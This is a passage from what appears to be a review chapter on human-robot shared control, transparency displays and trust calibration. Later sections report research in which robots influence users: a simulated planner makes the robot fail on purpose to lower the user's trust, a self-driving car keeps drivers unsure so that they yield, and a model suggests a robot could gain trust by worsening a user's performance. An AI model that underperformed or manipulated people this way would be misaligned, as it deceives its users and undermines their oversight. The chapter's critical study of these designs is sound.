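George and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. The researchers had warned them that the automation might cause collisions, so the experiment cannot show whether shared steering keeps drivers attentive when they expect nothing to go wrong. The sessions ran from December 2023 to April 2024, so the data are about as old as the owners' answers.

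### Objections to blending

Critics argue that blending makes authority unclear. If the arm knocks over a glass while α is 0.6, neither the user nor the robot chose that exact movement. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, some people followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising they were no longer in control. The agreement-based rule could encourage the same illusion, because a user who goes along with the model has almost no effect on the arm but sees it move as they intended.

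Defenders of shared control can reply that traded control also confuses people about who is in charge, as it did the Tesla and GM owners. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) judged both designs against the same six pitfalls of automation, including loss of awareness of the situation and the current mode, which is fairer than comparing either design with an ideal. Designers can also reduce the problem by giving the user the final say in any conflict and displaying the goal the robot has inferred.

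Another objection is that users and robots end up fighting each other. Mueller and colleagues note that some lane-centring systems stay on but resist steering so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them, which defeats the purpose of cooperation. Some carmakers let the resistance fall quickly as the driver keeps turning. Brief opposition can be useful. When Dragan and Srinivasa's robot headed for the wrong object, users immediately pushed the other way, which lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them. A robot can treat a sustained opposing push as a sign that it has the wrong goal.

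This only works if the user notices a wrong inference. Wrong inferences are most harmful when the robot is confident and the user is not paying attention, and none of the blending rules can correct that. Acting on several possible goals makes an early mistake less harmful, because the robot does not commit to one goal until it has better evidence. But it does not help if the right goal is missing from the robot's list. If the user wants to push a cup aside and the list includes only picking cups up, every inference will be wrong.

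### When full takeover is better

Takeover is better than blending when a compromise between the two commands would be worse than either command alone. Suppose a kettle is straight ahead of the arm, and the user wants to pass it on the right while the robot is heading to the left. If the commands are equally strong and each points 45 degrees away from the kettle, they are at right angles to each other. Fixed blending and the agreement-based rule then both set α to 0.5 and send the arm into the kettle, whereas takeover sends it right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blending methods can cause such collisions.

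Takeover is also better when the user has to work against the robot for more than a moment, or when the robot is often wrong. The agreement-based rule handles direct opposition almost as well, but takeover is easier to explain because the user alone steers while pushing. That also makes it easier to establish who caused a collision.

Blending is more useful when the user and the robot agree on the goal but the user's control is imprecise. Someone with a hand tremor might need the robot's steadying most while pushing the joystick, which is when takeover removes it. The same applies to someone using a low-cost joystick that cannot turn and move the gripper at the same time.

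The SAPS results do not show which method is best overall. Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm and agreement-based blending had the highest in simulation, but the researchers tested each method only against teleoperation and the model alone, not against the other two. Users were also divided. In simulation, seven of the 14 users ranked agreement-based blending first and six ranked takeover first. On the real arm, six of the 13 ranked takeover first, four ranked fixed blending first and three ranked agreement-based blending first.

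Takeover also needs a rule for returning control to the robot. In SAPS, the model resumes as soon as the user stops pushing, so if the user pauses to look at the cup, the arm may start moving in the wrong direction again. The traded steering in George and colleagues' simulator waited for a second and then gradually increased the automation's force. An arm that can safely hold still could wait longer, or stay where it is until the user presses a button.

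## Showing the robot's state and intentions

Someone sharing control with a robot arm has to notice that it has inferred the wrong goal before they can correct it. If they want the cup and the arm drifts towards the kettle, they see only a small sideways movement, which could also come from avoiding an obstacle or from a clumsy push on the joystick. A display that shows which object the arm is heading for removes this guesswork. But reading a display takes attention, and some kinds of information raise trust without helping users decide when to step in.

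### What to show and how

| What to show | What the user can do with it | Example for a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Know who is in control | A light on the arm that changes colour when the user takes over |
| Goal | Correct a wrong guess early | A box around the cup on a screen, or a voice that names it |
| Next action | Keep clear, or stop the arm in time | The planned path, projected onto the table |
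| Confidence | Decide how closely to watch | A vibration in the joystick when confidence drops |
| Limits | Avoid jobs the arm will fail at | A label giving the heaviest object it can lift |

A screen keeps information available, but the user has to look at it. Sound can reach a user who is looking elsewhere, but it doesn't last. Touch works only while the user is holding or wearing a device. Augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the user's view of the room, can label the object itself, but it usually requires a headset or tablet. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that used augmented reality or touch to communicate a robot's inferred goal.

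In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues had people mark out a region that a robot must not enter. They compared four kinds of feedback: none, the robot driving around the space, a virtual fence in augmented reality, and the region marked on a map. They asked whether people trusted that the robot had the right region and how confident they were that it could stay out. A virtual fence is good evidence that the robot has the right region but almost no evidence on the more important question of whether it can stay out, because a robot with the right map can still have faulty brakes.

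### Levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues proposed a widely used way to sort this information in 2014. Their three levels match the three parts of situation awareness. For the parcel arm, they might look like this:

1. What the robot is doing: "Taking this envelope to chute 7."
2. Why: "The postcode looks like Leeds, and chute 7 is for Leeds."
3. What it expects: "Dropping it in three seconds. One digit is smudged, so there is a 10% chance that this is the wrong chute."

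Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched a simulated robot on a map with three levels of information. The first level showed only a status icon, the second added surroundings such as terrain, and the third added uncertainty and projections. Participants trusted the robot more at the second and third levels than at the first. Showing the terrain can explain behavior that would otherwise look faulty, such as swerving to avoid rough ground. However, the higher ratings do not show that participants' trust better matched what the robot could do.

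Two other experiments in the same review were less encouraging. In one, participants saw still images, video clips or continuous video of a simulated robot teammate, and their trust did not differ significantly across the three formats. In the other, a simulated robot explained its abilities or its beliefs, such as the probability that a building contained dangerous chemicals. The explanations raised trust among people whose robot was reliable, as a designer would want, but did not improve performance.

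In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) instead divided the information by subject into four "models", each covering something a user should understand about a robot. The examples are based on his rescue drone.

| Model | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | What the robot is for, and how it generally behaves towards people | It may override an order, under stated conditions |
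| Task | Its current goal, progress, errors and ability in these conditions | It is hovering to check for signs of life, but its sensors work less well in mountains |
| Analytical | How it makes decisions | It combines satellite images with ground sensors |
| Environment | Terrain, weather, threats and time limits | It has climbed to avoid danger, which weakens its sensors |

The task model shows why displaying a robot's goal is useful. An operator who sees the drone hovering might think it is stuck. Knowing its goal helps the operator interpret the hovering, which makes sense if the drone is checking for signs of life but means something is wrong if the drone is supposed to be flying home.

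Lyons also separated what operators should learn in training from what a screen should show. Training is a good place to explain the robot's purpose and how it makes decisions, because these rarely change during a task, and the screen can then be kept for information that does change. For example, an operator who has learned that the drone uses ground sensors can take over its navigation after hearing that someone has tampered with them.

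Lyons also wanted robots to show what they have concluded about the user, including who is responsible for which task and whether the user seems overloaded. In shared control, the goal the robot infers is one such conclusion. It is a guess about the user, who can best judge whether it is right. Lyons proposed these ideas without testing them, and he noted that few studies had measured how transparency affects the performance of people and robots together.

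### Motion that reveals its goal

A robot can reveal its goal through how it moves. In *Legibility and predictability of robot motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two easily confused properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

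Suppose an arm is reaching for a cup that is 40 cm ahead and 15 cm to the left, and a kettle is the same distance ahead and 15 cm to the right. The path-based rule that infers a user's goal can also stand in for a person watching the arm. With the same cost as before (0.2 per extra centimetre) and equal odds at the start, the watcher's belief depends on the arm's first 10 cm:

| First 10 cm | Extra distance travelled to the cup | Probability of the cup, to the watcher |
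|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.8 cm | 50% |
| Directly towards the cup | 0 cm | 65% |
| 45 degrees to the left | 1.2 cm | 76% |

The exaggerated start makes the goal clearer but the path slightly longer. The swing would look odd to someone who already knows the arm is fetching the cup. Legible motion is therefore most useful when a person nearby has to guess quickly which object the arm will take, and pointless when there is only one object on the table.

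Motion is a less useful signal in shared control because the user produces part of it. In the earlier blending example, with the robot's share at 0.25, the arm veers only 9 degrees to the left when the user pushes straight ahead. Belsare and colleagues argue that motion alone may not reveal what the robot has inferred in such systems.

In their 2020 chapter *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues point out that a robot's path can make its goals legible but cannot easily express its capabilities. For example, an arm reaches for a wet glass in the same way whether or not its grip will hold.

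### Testing displays of the inferred goal

Belsare and colleagues tested whether showing the inferred goal helps, and how much detail to include. Their 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, used a game controller to steer a robot arm. Software estimated which object each person wanted from their joystick movements and a camera on the arm, then blended its commands with theirs. The researchers kept this software the same and changed only the feedback:

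- Sparse visual feedback put one box around the predicted object on a tablet.
- Rich visual feedback put boxes around all the candidate objects, with names, confidence scores and colours from red (low) to green (high).
- Sparse spoken feedback named the predicted object whenever the prediction changed.
- Rich spoken feedback gave the name and confidence score of every candidate above 40%.

Once the arm had picked something up, the feedback switched to where the user wanted to put it. Participants also tried the same assistance without feedback, and teleoperation without assistance. After practising, each person used all six versions, in random order, for each of two tasks. In one, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom. In the other, they took three items from a cluttered table of six objects and put them in the correct recycling bins.

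All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot correctly predicted the user's goal. They also reduced corrections, measured by how often the robot's prediction changed. Both results held in both tasks. The four kinds did not differ significantly, and naming or outlining the predicted object was enough to produce both improvements.

Since the software was identical, participants must have steered differently. Someone who sees a box around the wrong bottle can steer away from it at once instead of waiting for the arm to drift. Changes in prediction measure corrections only indirectly, because a user who doesn't notice a wrong prediction won't correct it either. But missing wrong predictions would not bring the robot's goal closer to the user's, so the improvement in agreement makes it unlikely that users were missing them.

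Trust followed a different pattern. In the sorting task, average trust was 5.52 out of 7 with sparse visual feedback and 4.56 without feedback, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. No other kind of feedback raised trust significantly in either task. Belsare and colleagues conclude that sparse visual feedback helps trust most when the scene is cluttered. But the evidence for that is thin, because sparse visual feedback raised trust almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, though that increase was not significant.

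Participants' favourite versions varied more clearly with the task. Each 4% is one person.

| Version | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving because they helped explain the robot's behaviour, but did not look at them while sorting. Rich speech was unpopular in both tasks. A user can ignore numbers on a screen, but a voice reading out percentages distracts from the task and starts again whenever the prediction changes. A few people preferred sparse speech because it let them keep watching the arm.

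Showing the whole probability distribution therefore gave no consistent benefit over showing the most likely goal. The evidence for this comes mainly from the visual displays. If the scores add up to 100%, no more than two objects can be above 40%, so rich speech gave users a shortlist of two at most.

The experiment did not vary how well the robot worked, so it cannot show whether feedback helped users calibrate their trust. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, since the robot followed users' goals better when they could see its guesses. Belsare and colleagues recommend testing the displays over longer periods and with people who have motor impairments, who may find it harder to look back and forth between a tablet and the arm.

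### Showing the robot's confidence

The percentages in that experiment are the robot's estimates of what the user wants. A score of 60% for the bottle means that the user probably wants the bottle, not that the arm has a 60% chance of picking it up. A user who confuses the two may pay less attention when the arm could still fail, so a display should make clear whether it shows confidence about the user's goal or about the arm's success.

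In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) continued their slalom experiments by studying feedback about a robot's confidence when users could take control from it. Labels on boxes along the course gave directions, which participants could read through the robot's camera. The robot appeared to read codes on the labels, so each wrong turn looked like a misread code. Participants pressed buttons during the run to report that their trust had risen or fallen.

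The live ratings showed that trust fell after early failures, a drop that end-of-run questionnaires had masked. Trust also showed inertia, meaning that it depended on its previous level as well as on the robot's latest performance. A user's trust may therefore stay low for some time after the robot's performance has recovered.

According to Yanco, one of the researchers, 12 people received no feedback and 16 received it, split into two groups of eight that saw different kinds of indicator. The feedback improved participants' choice of modes, but it also increased switching and workload, and it did not change their trust. Information about a machine's state can change how people use it without changing their opinion of it, as a car's fuel gauge does.

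The people without feedback were 37 years old on average and those with it were 22, so age may account for some of the differences between the groups. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a real effect on trust. The project's final report, published on the grants database Grantome, states that status feedback can improve trust, which conflicts with Yanco's summary. Both sources report the higher workload, so that effect is better established than any effect on trust.

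Feedback could also improve trust without changing its average level, by making it follow the robot's performance from moment to moment. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues describe this as the ideal in *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (2013).

Yanco advises providing feedback only when the robot is failing. The user has to keep reading a constant display but can act on it only when something is wrong. If an arm handles 100 envelopes, fails on five and gives ten false alarms, the operator has at most 15 alerts to read instead of 100 confidence scores.

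But a lack of alerts may mean that the robot is working well, that it has missed its own failure, or that the alert system is broken. A small steady light can show that the alert system is running, but nothing on the screen can reveal a failure that the robot does not detect. Designers can still warn users about limits they already know. The Mach-E could have shown a notice whenever it went above 65 mph with cruise control on, without having to detect the stopped Honda.

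Belsare and colleagues' results do not contradict this advice, even though their displays stayed on. Their participants were steering continuously and could use the inferred goal at every moment. Desai and colleagues' participants had other work to do while the robot drove. (A later section covers warnings and apologies around a failure.)

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A confidence display can also make decisions worse. Suppose the parcel operator believes whatever percentage the arm displays and uses the earlier formulas to choose the cheapest option. Costs are in cents per parcel.

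| Parcel | True chance of success | Displayed | The operator's choice | Cost | Cost with an accurate display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose plastic bag | 70% | 95% | Watch | 7.96 | 6 |
| Loose plastic bag | 70% | 99.9% | Leave the arm alone | 30 | 6 |
| Rigid box | 99.9% | 95% | Watch | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| Rigid box | 99.9% | 70% | Sort by hand | 6 | 0.10 |

The most expensive error is overconfidence that leads the operator to stop watching. It costs an extra 24 cents per bag, about four times as much as the worst case of underconfidence. Many smaller errors cost nothing, because watching is the best choice over a wide range of success rates. A light with three states (leave it, watch it, sort it by hand) could replace the percentages and would support the same decisions with less reading, provided the designer sets the thresholds correctly.

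A display can also be accurate on average but useless. If the arm showed the same overall success rate for every parcel, the operator would watch everything and lose the benefit of treating boxes, envelopes and bags differently.

To check a display, a designer can group past attempts by the confidence displayed and count the failures in each group. Of 200 attempts marked 95%, about 10 should fail. If 20 failed, the display would almost certainly be overstating the arm's ability. The sample should include attempts with unfamiliar parcels and dirty cameras, because confidence estimates that are accurate in ordinary conditions may not be accurate in new ones.

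Explanations can be wrong too. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, note that a robot may recognise objects well and report its accuracy correctly, but be poor at explaining which factors affected a decision or when it is likely to err. A convincing explanation can then keep the user from noticing when to step in. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations were longer. People judged accuracy better when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence. Those experiments used written questions, but robots that talk could cause similar misjudgements.

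### When users trust more because they see less

The Grantome report also states that decreasing operators' situation awareness increased their trust in the robot. This finding probably comes from *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* (2013), by Desai, Medvedev and colleagues. In its two sets of experiments, operators with poor situation awareness used the robot's autonomy more, and their performance fell even when the automation worked reliably.

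The paper's abstract reports more reliance, whereas the project report refers to more trust. More reliance doesn't necessarily mean more trust, because an operator who can't see enough to steer may hand control to a robot they distrust, as some of Ruan and colleagues' participants seem to have done. The better-supported finding is that operators who see less rely on the robot more and perform worse.

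Either version makes trust a bad goal for a display. A designer asked to increase trust, or the use of autonomy, could do so by shrinking the camera picture, which would make the robot and its operator perform worse. A good display might justifiably lower an operator's trust by showing near misses that had previously gone unnoticed. Sanneman and Shah recommend combining trust ratings with a measure of behaviour, and comparing both with what the robot can do.

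### Appearance and social cues

Users also draw conclusions about a robot from its face, voice or product name, which designers may not think of as displays. Malle and colleagues argue that social cues are misleading when a robot lacks the abilities that go with them in people. For example, a person who follows your gaze is usually paying attention to the same thing as you, but a robot can follow your gaze using a simple program, without any understanding.

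When a robot shows one ability, people also expect others. For example, a person who asks "How are you?" can normally understand the reply, but a robot that asks may have no speech recognition. Malle and colleagues give the more serious example of a robot that can tutor a child but cannot recognise that the child is choking. Physical features such as arms and fingers lead people to expect perception, learning and communication, while facial features lead them to expect emotions and a sense of right and wrong.

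Malle and colleagues mainly compare the Roomba vacuum cleaner with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a head that appears to follow people. A Roomba looks like an appliance, and its owner soon learns how well it cleans. Pepper's makers advertised an "emotional engine", although Malle and colleagues report that it had no internal model of emotion. They expect people to overestimate Pepper and be disappointed. This is plausible, but their chapter is a review and does not measure what people expect of Pepper.

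Animated displays can also raise trust. In *See What I Mean?* (2025), 37 passers-by navigated with a robot when the person and the robot each had only part of the map. The robot had either animated or static eyes and icons, and people who saw the animated version reported the most trust and satisfaction. The animation may have made the robot's messages easier to understand or just made the robot more appealing. The eyes and icons changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

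Malle and colleagues doubt that telling people about a robot's limits is enough. People don't read manuals, and some reactions are automatic. In one study, people took the visual perspective of a highly humanlike robot even after hearing that it was a wax figure. A robot that explains its own limits fluently may also seem more intelligent than it is.

Malle and colleagues therefore recommend "restrained design", which means leaving out signals that overstate what a robot can do and adding abilities in small steps. Names can overstate abilities too. They cite a study in which people overestimated the abilities of Tesla's cars more than those of comparable brands, and they contrast Tesla's "Autopilot" with more modest names such as "Traffic Jam Assist". But they acknowledge that small steps may not work for cars, because once a car drives itself most of the time, people may start to behave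 like passengers even if the latest version has changed little.

A restrained design can still include eyes that turn to the next parcel to show the operator the arm's goal. But if the arm can't detect a hand in its workspace, eyes that follow the operator are dangerous because the operator may assume that it can.

### Choosing the content, amount and channel

A designer could work through these steps:

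1. List the decisions that the user has to make during the task, such as whether to stop the arm, and what they need to know for each. Leave out anything that would not change a decision.
2. Teach what stays the same before the user starts. Sanneman and Shah suggest covering the robot's purpose, process and performance. A factory robot might state that it lifts up to 10 kg but cannot sense people, that it follows a fixed schedule, and that it places 90% of items correctly.
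3. Start with the current mode and goal. Add confidence only if it would change what the user does, and show it as a recommended action if that is easier to read. In a cluttered scene, show one prediction and let the user ask for more.
4. Choose the channel by where the user's eyes and hands are. Use graphics for positions and paths, short sounds for changes, and touch for someone who is already holding a control. Avoid long speech while the user is steering.
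5. Keep the goal visible while the user is steering. For a user who is supervising alongside other work, show problems and known limits when they arise.
6. Compare the displayed confidence with actual results, and remove any feature that suggests an ability the robot lacks.
7. Try the robot with and without the display, including trials in which it fails. *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* notes that most existing studies cover normal operation, although real factories also have communication delays, robot failures and sensor problems. Count how often users step in when they should, and measure their workload.

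For the parcel arm, this might produce a modest display, with a screen beside the gripper's camera view showing the chosen chute and a light showing whether the operator should leave the next parcel to the arm, watch the arm sort it, or sort it themselves. A short tone would sound when the light changed. The operator would learn during training that the arm has trouble with loose plastic bags. The display would give the reasons for a choice of chute only when the operator asked, since reading them for every envelope could easily take more time than correcting the mistakes this would prevent.

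## Adapting the robot's behaviour to the user's trust

The parcel arm shows every operator the same display, although one operator may keep overriding good choices while another has stopped looking. A robot could instead estimate how much each user trusts it and adjust its tasks or displays to suit, as well as its level of autonomy. The designer then has to decide what the robot should use the estimate for, which is contentious because a robot that can predict someone's trust can also exploit it.

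### How trust changes with experience

A very simple model puts trust (T) on a scale from 0 to 1 and updates it after every attempt. Suppose that a success moves trust 10% of the way to 1 and a failure moves it 30% of the way to 0:

- After a success: new trust = T + 0.1(1 − T)
- After a failure: new trust = T − 0.3T

If a user's trust starts at 0.60, it rises to 0.64 after a success and then falls to 0.45 after a failure. Four more successes bring it to 0.638, so it takes a fifth to get back to 0.64.

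The imbalance also lowers trust in the long run. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time, average trust settles at about 0.86, and if it succeeds 70% of the time, at about 0.44. With equal steps of 10%, average trust would settle at the robot's actual success rate. Someone who reacts more strongly to failures than to successes will underestimate the robot however long they work with it, although such caution may be reasonable when failures have serious consequences.

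People differ in how they react. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants adjusted how widely the robots spread out and reported when their trust rose or fell. The researchers fitted a switched-linear model, which uses one straight-line equation when the robots are doing better than a benchmark and another when they are doing worse. They then sorted participants into three groups:

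| Group | Share of participants | How trust changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Rose and fell in a roughly symmetrical way |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose, slow to gain |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | Quick to gain, slow to lose |

By these labels, the 10% and 30% update describes only the pessimistic third. But the researchers grouped people by how strongly their trust depended on its previous level, not by how strongly it responded to performance. In the ambivalent group, the fitted response to bad performance was about 2.7 times as strong as to equally good performance, so the simple update may suit some people in that group too. In both of the pessimistic group's equations, better performance slightly lowers trust, which is odd. The optimistic group had only about four people.

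Groups are practical because a robot might place a new user in one after a few ratings, instead of fitting a model to each person. In a second session, the group models' largest errors were smaller than those of a single model for everyone. But Williams, Chapman and colleagues built the group models from frequent ratings, pausing the simulation whenever 45 seconds had passed without one. They have not yet used the models to control a robot.

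### Inferring trust from what the user does

A robot that keeps asking for ratings gets in the way, so most designs infer trust from whether the user relies on the robot or intervenes. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, did this with people who received advice from a simulated robot. They treated trust as either high or low, and estimated that people with high trust agreed with the advice 97.9% of the time and people with low trust 0.3% of the time. Suppose the robot is 87% sure that a user's trust is high, and the user then disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of high trust is:

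(0.871 × 0.021) / (0.871 × 0.021 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13

One disagreement is enough to reverse the estimate. The model's "trust" is therefore little more than agreement, and the model would misclassify a user who trusts the robot but has noticed a mistake.

Users' confidence in their own ability also makes it harder to infer their trust from their behaviour. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, had 340 people steer a penguin around obstacles in an online game. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which made their mouse movements larger or smaller. In the fitted model, players with high self-confidence used the assistant about 89% of the time when they trusted it and 10% when they did not. Players with low self-confidence used it about half the time either way, so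 their choices were almost no guide to their trust.

The model predicted these choices better than the older rule that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.72 and the rule scored 0.58. In the model, when players with low trust and low self-confidence got worse at the game, their trust in the assistant nearly always rose, perhaps because they blamed themselves. The estimated probabilities of 98% or more look suspiciously high for a model with 152 parameters, but the pattern is worrying because a robot that worsens a nervous user's performance could plausibly gain trust by doing so. The researchers left the design of a robot that responds to these states for later work.

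Other models also account for the situation. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes the difficulty of a delivery as a factor in whether a person hands it to the robot, since someone who keeps only the hard deliveries may still trust the robot. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes a mobile robot arm whose supervisors also had to track a moving target. The robot estimated their trust from their interventions and their engagement in the tracking task from their scores, and used both estimates to decide when to ask for help. The median score was 65.75 with this policy and 57 when the robot always tried by itself, and people interrupted the robot 16 times instead of 23. *When To Seek Help* (2024) reports a similar experiment in which performance and trust were both higher when the robot took trust into account.

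### Planning when trust is hidden

Many of these systems use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The designer specifies the possible states, the available actions, what the robot can observe, how likely each action is to change the state, and a reward for each outcome. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the robot does not have to remember the full history. The robot cannot see the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, which can mean giving up some reward now to learn about the user or change their trust.

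Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, applied this to a robot arm clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The state was the set of objects left and the user's trust from 1 to 7, and the robot's action was to reach for one of the objects. The user could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The rewards were:

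| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| User steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these rewards, a user should let the robot take the glass only if its chance of success is above 75%, and the can only if it is above 67%. The user loses nothing if the robot fails with a bottle.

The researchers assumed that users roughly follow this logic, letting the robot continue with probability 1/(1 + e^(−V)), where V is the reward the user expects. If a user thinks the robot has a 60% chance of success, V for the glass is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, and the user lets the robot continue only 14% of the time. Under the simple update above, moving the three bottles first raises the user's estimate to 71%, and the user then lets the robot take the glass 38% of the time.

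Chen and colleagues fitted their own version to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. The model with trust fitted people's choices only slightly better than one without it, despite having more parameters. Using the model with trust, the robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. A "myopic" robot that ignored trust started with the glass because it carried the highest reward.

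The trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments, one with 201 people watching videos and one with 20 people beside a real arm. Users in the video experiment stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Users beside the real arm never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The way average trust developed did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the trust-aware robot benefited mainly from attempting the glass at a better time.

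The researchers did not compare the planner with a robot that always moves the easy objects first, which would have followed much the same order without estimating trust. The robot in the experiments also never failed, so every intervention was a case of disuse. The results therefore show that the planner can reduce disuse, but not that it can prevent misuse.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues used calculations to explore misuse. They assumed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, so letting it try would earn an average reward of −7.8. They also let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3.

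The planner then had the robot reach for the can first, to find out how much the user trusted it. If the user stepped in, trust was already low and the robot did not need to reduce it. If the user let it continue, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose, so that the user would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

Dropping three bottles loses at most 0.9 in reward, so it is worthwhile if it makes the user at least 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot take the glass. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the reduction would have to be about 38 points.

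Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues conclude that always maximising trust can harm performance, which is a fair conclusion from the model. But a person who cleared the whole table by hand would have scored 0. Both policies did worse because the robot had to reach for every object, including the glass, and had no way to leave it for the user or say that it would probably drop it. The researchers never tried deliberate failure on people, so nobody knows whether users would react as the model predicts. (The next section covers how people respond to real failures.)

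### Choosing how much to show

A gentler way to reduce excessive trust is to show the user more information. In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen as quickly as possible. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were there, while heavy armour always took 7 seconds. The robot advised them which to wear and was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this. With low transparency, they saw only the robot's report and advice. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency added both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

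Half the buildings contained gunmen, so advice to wear light armour was wrong 30% of the time, and following it took an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds. Someone who saw only the advice should have ignored it and always worn heavy armour. Agreeing with advice to wear light armour was misuse unless the person had other evidence, which the images provided.

The researchers modelled trust and workload from the choices and response times of 196 people. More information did not simply raise trust. In most situations, the images were the display most likely to move someone from high trust to low, because they exposed bad advice. They were also the most likely to keep a busy person's workload high. The software chose a display for each building by maximising a weighted sum:

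Total reward = ζ × (reward for good decisions) + (1 − ζ) × (reward for quick responses)

With ζ at 0.50, the robot never showed the images because reading them took too long. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when trust was very probably high, which is when people were most likely to accept bad advice without checking.

In tests with another 197 people, always showing the images led to the best decisions but slow responses, while always hiding them led to the worst decisions but fast responses. The adaptive versions fell between the two on both measures. The version with ζ at 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than a constant medium display, so a designer can use ζ to trade speed against accuracy. It is less clear that estimating trust helped, because the researchers did not test a simple rule such as showing the images whenever the robot advised light armour, the only advice that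 could lead to a 20-second penalty.

### Influencing people without informing them

Robots can also change what people believe by making their intentions unclear. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied a self-driving car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same human driver. If the car is always considerate, the driver learns that it will give way and stops letting it in. Thirty people drove in a simulator and met each of three versions of the car 20 times. The transparent version made it easy to see that it would give way, while the influence version kept drivers unsure so that they would be cautious. The adaptive version switched from being transparent to keeping the driver unsure when its merges often failed or the driver seemed to expect it to give way.

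| Median rating, 1 to 7 | Transparent | Adaptive | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Feeling tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The adaptive car got drivers to yield about as well as the influence car did. Drivers trusted it more than the influence car but less than the transparent one. Their lower trust compared with the transparent car may have been justified, since it is harder to drive safely beside a car that hides what it will do next.

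Mun and colleagues argue that unpredictability makes drivers yield. In simulation, a car that was assertive but predictable did no better than the considerate one. But they programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when certain, so this result largely follows from their assumptions. The 30 real drivers never met the obvious alternative, a car that signalled clearly and then merged firmly. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) proposes that vehicles should persuade people through signals in their motion, but its evidence is also from simulation, and it assumes that trust never changes.

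A friendly manner can raise trust too. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) describes a pilot in which people solved a mystery with a small talking robot. A neutral version answered questions and checked in after silences. A responsive version also offered encouragement, sympathy and unrequested help when someone seemed to be struggling. Among the 24 people whose conversations with the robot worked well enough to analyse, average trust on one questionnaire was 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On another questionnaire, the averages were 77 and 59. Puzzle accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance.

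Trust rose a lot without clear evidence that the team performed better, which is a warning for calibration. But the pilot does not show that trust became less accurate. It had so few participants that it could have missed a real gain in performance, and on the puzzle that required the robot's help, 64% of people with the responsive robot succeeded, compared with 30% of the others. The responsive robot also gave more helpful guidance, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. When the researchers included five people whose conversations had broken down, the estimated effect on trust fell by about half and was no longer clearly above zero.

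In Heron and Lau's study, the robot knew the answer to the first puzzle, but for the second it had neither the solution nor access to the clues. A well-calibrated user would trust its guidance more on the first. The researchers measured trust only once, after both puzzles, so the ratings cannot show whether people noticed the difference. A larger study could test calibration directly.

### Whether managing trust is manipulation

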